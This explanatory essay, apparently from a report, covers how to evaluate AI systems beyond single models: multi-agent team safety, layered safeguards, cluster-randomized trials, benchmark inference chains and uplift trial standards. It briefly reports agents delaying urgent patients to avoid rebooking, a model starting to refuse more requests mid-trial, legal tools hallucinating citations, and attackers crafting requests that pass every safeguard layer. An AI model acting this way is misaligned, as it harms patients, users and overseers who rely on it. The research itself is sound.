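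Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably make teams as safe as single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. One would expect this if copies of a model share blind spots, but the study didn't test reviewers running on a different model. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. With both measures, teams were about as safe as single agents in the sepsis task. In the news task, they came close with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

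The study used only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one. Some people might prefer a cheaper program that misses a few more cases, though probably not one that misses most of them.

The agents in these teams had a common goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something scarce. It ran 77 scenarios with up to five models and compared the separate agents with a single agent that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The third shows the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the displaced patient.

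| What the agents share | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% | 92% |
| A full clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% |

Larger groups sharing the job budget often did very little. When the number of agents running Claude Sonnet 5 rose from four to sixteen, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but booked the urgent patient on a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

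In the clinic, when Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose sharply to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's rate without these instructions. A bad result from a group of agents may therefore reflect the group's setup more than any fixed limit of the model. But in many real settings, nobody can give every agent the same instructions.

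### Layers of safeguards

A system can also be much safer than its model. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 100 harmful requests, a filter misses 1 in 20 harmful responses, and staff who monitor accounts fail to stop 1 in 10 of the remaining cases. If these failures are independent, the chance that a harmful request gets through is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. A red team that tested only the model would correctly report a 1% failure rate, which is 200 times as high as the rate for the whole system.

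Independence is a strong assumption, because a request that is subtle enough to fool the model may also fool the filter. Without it, the chance that all three layers fail is

P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model failed) × P(monitoring fails, given that both failed)

If the filter misses half of the harmful responses that get past the model, and the staff miss half of what remains, 1 in 400 harmful requests gets through, 50 times as many as before. The filter could still miss an average of only 1 in 20 on a standard set of harmful responses. Testers therefore need to measure each layer on the cases that got past the earlier ones. Attackers make independent failures even less likely, because they look for requests that get past every layer at once.

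Layers that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness. In Paliskara and colleagues' fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, often before reading a message about what one member of the group wanted. The researchers added a simple software check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, so the safeguard didn't depend on the model recognizing that it was about to make a mistake. When they reran failed cases with Opus 5, the agents honored the person's request 73% of the time with the check and 46% without it.

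Each layer can also block legitimate requests. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of them, and rarely the same ones, users lose about 3%. A company may be tempted to remove a layer that seems to do nothing. The makers of the Therac-25 left out some of the hardware protection that the Therac-20 had, and relied on software instead. Leveson warns that a long period without accidents makes people more confident even if the risk hasn't changed. A filter that has blocked nothing for a year may be useless, but it may also be the only layer that would stop the next attack.

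## Studies and checks that match the level of the claim

The best support for a claim about a system is generally a study of that system. For example, a company can test whether a filter still matters by running its whole product with and without it. Such studies are often small, slow or expensive, and some leave the causes of a result unclear. When nobody can run one in time, the alternative is to connect lower-level findings explicitly and check each connection.

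### Randomizing teams, firms and markets

In cluster randomization, researchers assign a treatment to whole groups, such as offices or towns, instead of to individuals. The result then includes the effects of colleagues sharing what they learn from AI or competing for the same work, which would distort a comparison between individuals.

A study that compares teams has fewer independent units than one that compares the same number of individuals. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) studied creative decisions by 150 teams of three students in China, with 30 teams in each of five conditions. Its chance of detecting an effect reached 80% only for effects of about 0.74 standard deviations or more, which is large. If the same 450 students had worked alone, in five groups of 90, the study would have had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.42. Teams with AI throughout the process did differ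 significantly from the control group, but an effect of about 0.37 would have had only about a 30% chance of reaching significance.

When researchers measure individuals within randomized groups, a standard formula gives the number of independent people that the sample is worth:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here n is the number of people, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between the results of people in the same group. Suppose a company randomizes 60 offices of 50 people, and r is 0.1. Its 3,000 employees provide about as much information as 508 independent people. Doubling the size of every office would raise that number to only about 550, while doubling the number of offices would raise it to about 1,017.

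Researchers can also randomize firms. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganized their production around AI. Compared with the rest, these startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, without wanting more workers. A researcher who had counted only tasks would have greatly underestimated the gain.

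According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm in the experiment received AI credits, access to leading models and technical training. The experiment therefore measured the value of knowing where to use AI, not the value of AI itself. The largest revenue gains were among the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical startup gained. Some of the new customers may also have switched from companies outside the study.

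A huge sample doesn't guarantee a result about a whole market. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with seven uses of AI at an online retailer, with up to 13 million subjects in the largest experiment. The retailer measured sales, which are much closer to its goals than the time it takes to write a product description. But buyers who encountered the AI made up less than 3% of active shoppers in each experiment. This kept interference small, but it also means the results can't show what would happen if every shopper encountered the AI and sellers adjusted to it.

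Airbnb tried to measure interference directly in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020). If one apartment becomes cheaper, it may take guests from a similar apartment nearby, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of a lower price on total bookings. The researchers sorted listings into clusters. They randomized the price change listing by listing in some clusters, and cluster by cluster in the rest, so that all listings in a cluster got the same treatment. A difference between the two estimates would reveal interference. The researchers warn that clustering may not remove much of the bias, even when the bias is large, because guests can also choose between listings in different clusters.

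### Varying the share who get AI

Randomizing whole groups can capture interference without showing how large it is. To measure its size, researchers can use a randomized saturation design, in which they vary the share of people treated in each group, as Crépon and colleagues did with job counseling in France. They can then see how other people's AI use affects people without AI by comparing those in groups where few colleagues have it with those in groups where many do.

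This design needs many groups. Suppose two offices give AI to 20% of their staff and two give it to 60%, and employees without AI do worse in the second pair. Researchers can check whether this is luck by comparing the difference with the differences under every other way of assigning the two shares to the offices. With four offices there are only six ways, so even the most extreme result has a 1 in 6 chance of arising by luck. With three offices at each level the chance is 1 in 20, and with five it is 1 in 252.

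*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests of this kind for experiments with few groups. The paper applies the tests to a cash-transfer program for schoolgirls in Malawi and finds no statistically significant evidence against the hypotheses examined. Because there were so few areas at each level, this is weak evidence that the program had no effect on girls who received no money.

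Their methods assume that people in one group don't affect people in another, and that only the number of treated people in a group matters, not who they are. Both assumptions could fail for AI. Remote workers compete across cities, and giving AI to a team's only code reviewer may matter more than giving it to one of its eight programmers.

*Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) shows that making a saturation design better at identifying effects on other people makes it worse at detecting the average effect of treatment. Researchers with a fixed budget therefore have to decide which effect matters more for their claim.

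### Time, money and control

Development economists have had similar debates. Muralidharan and Niehaus (2017), in *Experimentation at Scale*, found that trials of development programs published in top journals over the previous 15 years were typically small, both in the number of people treated and in the size of the units randomized. They also found enough large trials to conclude that such trials are feasible.

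Even trials of individuals can be too slow to keep up with AI development. The novice laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors, writing for METR. Four new frontier models launched while it ran. The author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since a leading biology benchmark cost even more, an estimated $2.9 million. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run before each release.

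Companies could provide cheaper evidence by releasing products in stages. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies often have to do this anyway, since they can't give a new tool to everybody at once. If they choose the first users at random, or for reasons unrelated to people's skill, those who get the tool later form a comparison group. But the delay may be short. The Alibaba experiment in *Generative AI in Action* compared new customer-service agents with and without an AI assistant for four weeks, and the company gave the assistant to all agents the day after it ended. Four weeks is long enough to measure how agents handle chats, but not how AI changes hiring or pay.

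Some systems have no comparison group. An outside assessor with access to a whole organization can measure how fast it is changing, as METR did at Anthropic, but cannot compare it with the same organization without AI. The assessor therefore has to judge how much of the change AI caused.

### When two sound findings do not make a chain

People often reach a system-level claim by combining studies. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two well-supported inferences do not automatically make a well-supported chain. In symbols,

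Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr(C) means that the evidence for inference C is good enough for its intended use. C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then inference C₂.

Reynolds checks a chain of studies by comparing five features wherever one study is supposed to connect to the next. The table compares these features for a test of legal reasoning and a law firm that wants to use AI for research memos.

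| Feature | Legal reasoning test | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI model | The model plus a legal database, instructions and a lawyer's review |
| Population | Questions written to fixed rules | Research requests from the firm's clients |
| Conditions | The test supplies the legal materials | The software has to search for them |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect in the final memo |
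| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

All five differ, although people might call both "legal tasks". Each difference requires evidence linking the two, such as a study showing that models with higher test scores produce better memos at the firm.

Reynolds gives an example of two accurate findings that don't show whether the final legal memos are reliable. A model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. But suppose the software fails to find a decisive court ruling in 20% of cases, and the lawyers don't search for missing rulings. One memo in five then has a serious defect that neither study would have revealed.

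Something similar happened with commercial legal research tools, which companies advertised as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because they drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The companies had inferred that the answers were reliable from a feature of one component, without publishing evidence for that step.

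A chain can fail even when all five features match. Suppose one study measures how many defective drafts two AI systems produce, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of the defects in the same drafts. The first system has a low test score and produces 40 defective drafts per 100, mostly with invented citations. The second has a high score and produces only 10, but most of those omit a ruling, which is harder to notice than an invented citation.

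| | Defective drafts | Defects lawyers catch | Defects left | Defects left if lawyers caught 90% from each system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring system | 40 | 39 | 1 | 4 |
| High-scoring system | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The lawyers do catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. But anyone who applied this average to both systems would choose the wrong one. The correct calculation is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

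where B is the test score, D is the state of the draft, Z is the state of the final memo, and the sum covers every possible state of the draft. The second study provides only P(Z | D), the average result of review, which is enough if the test score reveals nothing more about how well review works. The calculation for layers of safeguards has the same requirement.

### The law firm's own study

Reynolds then describes how the firm could get the evidence it needs. The results are invented, but they show what such a study could settle. The firm considers using AI for two kinds of question in Ontario employment law: whether a dismissal clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get. It takes 200 past requests of each kind. Before the software produces any memos, two lawyers independently list the rulings that each memo must cite. Other people then check every memo before and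 after a lawyer reviews it.

The firm decides in advance to accept a use only if no memo cites a source that nobody can find and the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect. It also repeats the test after adding irrelevant cases to the search results.

| Request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on the defect rate | Memos with untraceable citations | Result |
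|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | below 2.35% | 0 | Accept |
| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | below 3.11% | 0 | Undecided |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | above 5.90% | 2 | Reject |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | above 8.41% | 3 | Reject |

Pooling the two kinds of request under normal conditions would give a defect rate of 4.75%, above the firm's 3% limit, and the firm might have rejected a use that worked. The accepted result applies only to this version of the software, this review procedure and this kind of request. The firm chose the 3% limit itself, and it still has to weigh the lawyers' time, confidentiality and the alternatives.

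The study doesn't confirm that the model's test score predicts good legal work. It tested one system, so the score was the same for all 400 requests and couldn't explain why some memos failed. Finding out whether the score predicts defects would require running several systems on the same requests. Reynolds calls the firm's study a replacement for the benchmark because it supports the decision without using the score. A replacement is often better when a company has a narrow decision to make.

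No single party can check a whole chain. The developer knows how it tested the model, while the firm knows what clients ask and which mistakes its lawyers miss. Outside evaluators can examine both sides, but they need more information than a product's name. Developers should therefore keep detailed results as well as averages. In one set of 32 comparisons that Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant text to test questions typically changed a model's average score by 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions moved by about 6.8 points. Customers couldn't tell from the average whether scores had dropped on the questions most like their own work.

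### Is the audit new?

One objection is that existing theory already covers this problem. Michael Kane's argument-based approach to validity, which comes from educational testing, requires evidence for every assumption between a test score and its use, including the assumptions that join two studies. Reynolds agrees that Kane's theory can cover the problem, but replies that it leaves people to identify those joining assumptions themselves. Kane compares an argument to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that the links connect. Studies of AI often come from separate organizations that never planned to combine them, so it is worth checking first whether they connect.

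The reply makes a convincing case for a checklist, but not for a new theory. Reynolds acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether people who use the audit make better decisions. Someone could also fill in every field with weak evidence, or keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's work on transportability is mathematically stronger but covers fewer cases. They use diagrams of how two settings differ to determine whether researchers can calculate a causal effect in one from an experiment in the other. In a simple case, the calculation only requires reweighting the groups in the experiment. Suppose AI saves beginners 30% of their time and experts 5%. The average saving in a trial with equal numbers of each will be 17.5%. If a firm where one worker in ten is a beginner differs from the trial in no other relevant way, it should expect an average saving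 of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%.

This calculation can extend a result from one group of workers to another, but not from time saved to profit. Reynolds recommends using the stricter causal methods where they apply and the audit for the whole chain.

### Standards for uplift trials

A chain also needs sound evidence at the start, and uplift trials have their own problems. Paskov and colleagues listed nine challenges based on their interviews in the summer of 2025. The one they consider most specific to language models is that the treatment can change during the trial. One researcher noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name hadn't changed. Participants in the control group can also cheat, since someone limited to the internet can still open a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. And people know whether they are using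 AI, so their expectations may affect their performance.

The interviewees suggested fixed model versions, restricted laptops for the control group, and an "amnesty" after the trial in which participants can admit to breaking the rules. Short, tightly controlled trials prevent people from sharing AI or advice, but they are less like real work. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews may not cover problems that arise in companies' private trials.

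Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several different studies that agree. Agreement makes a finding more credible, but it doesn't show that the finding holds at a higher level.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles and 33 guidelines for these trials. The principles concern whether a study measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics support it, and whether other people can check the work. Under the guidelines, researchers should publish their plans in advance, track who actually used AI, report harms such as loss of skill, and say where readers should not apply the results.

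Kelly and colleagues want new claims about AI's effects to meet a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to reduce false positives. They suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available. A trial with two equal groups would need about 435 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 at the stricter threshold, and about 256 at the usual one. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants.

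This strictness makes it harder to study higher levels. Kelly and colleagues recommend cluster randomization when participants are likely to affect each other, but a trial of three-person teams would then need about 435 teams, or 1,300 people, to detect an effect of the same size. In the example of offices with different shares of AI users, no result could meet the threshold with fewer than five offices at each of the two shares. Applied rigidly, the standard would favor precise studies of individuals over rougher studies of the systems people care about. Kelly and colleagues allow weaker results to count as "suggestive", and they note that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

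### Questions to ask about a claim

Readers can put the following questions to any claim that goes beyond the level of its evidence:

- What did the researchers measure, and what is the claim about? If these differ, which evidence or stated assumption connects them?
- Where one study leads to the next, do the object, population, conditions, outcome and period match?
- Does the second finding hold for the particular cases that the first one passes on, or only on average?
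- What else limits the final result, and did AI change that too?
- What would happen if everyone used the tool, and how would competitors, customers or attackers respond?
- Which gains or harms could the study have missed because it was too small, too short or too narrow?
- What observation would show that the claim is wrong, and who is in a position to make it?
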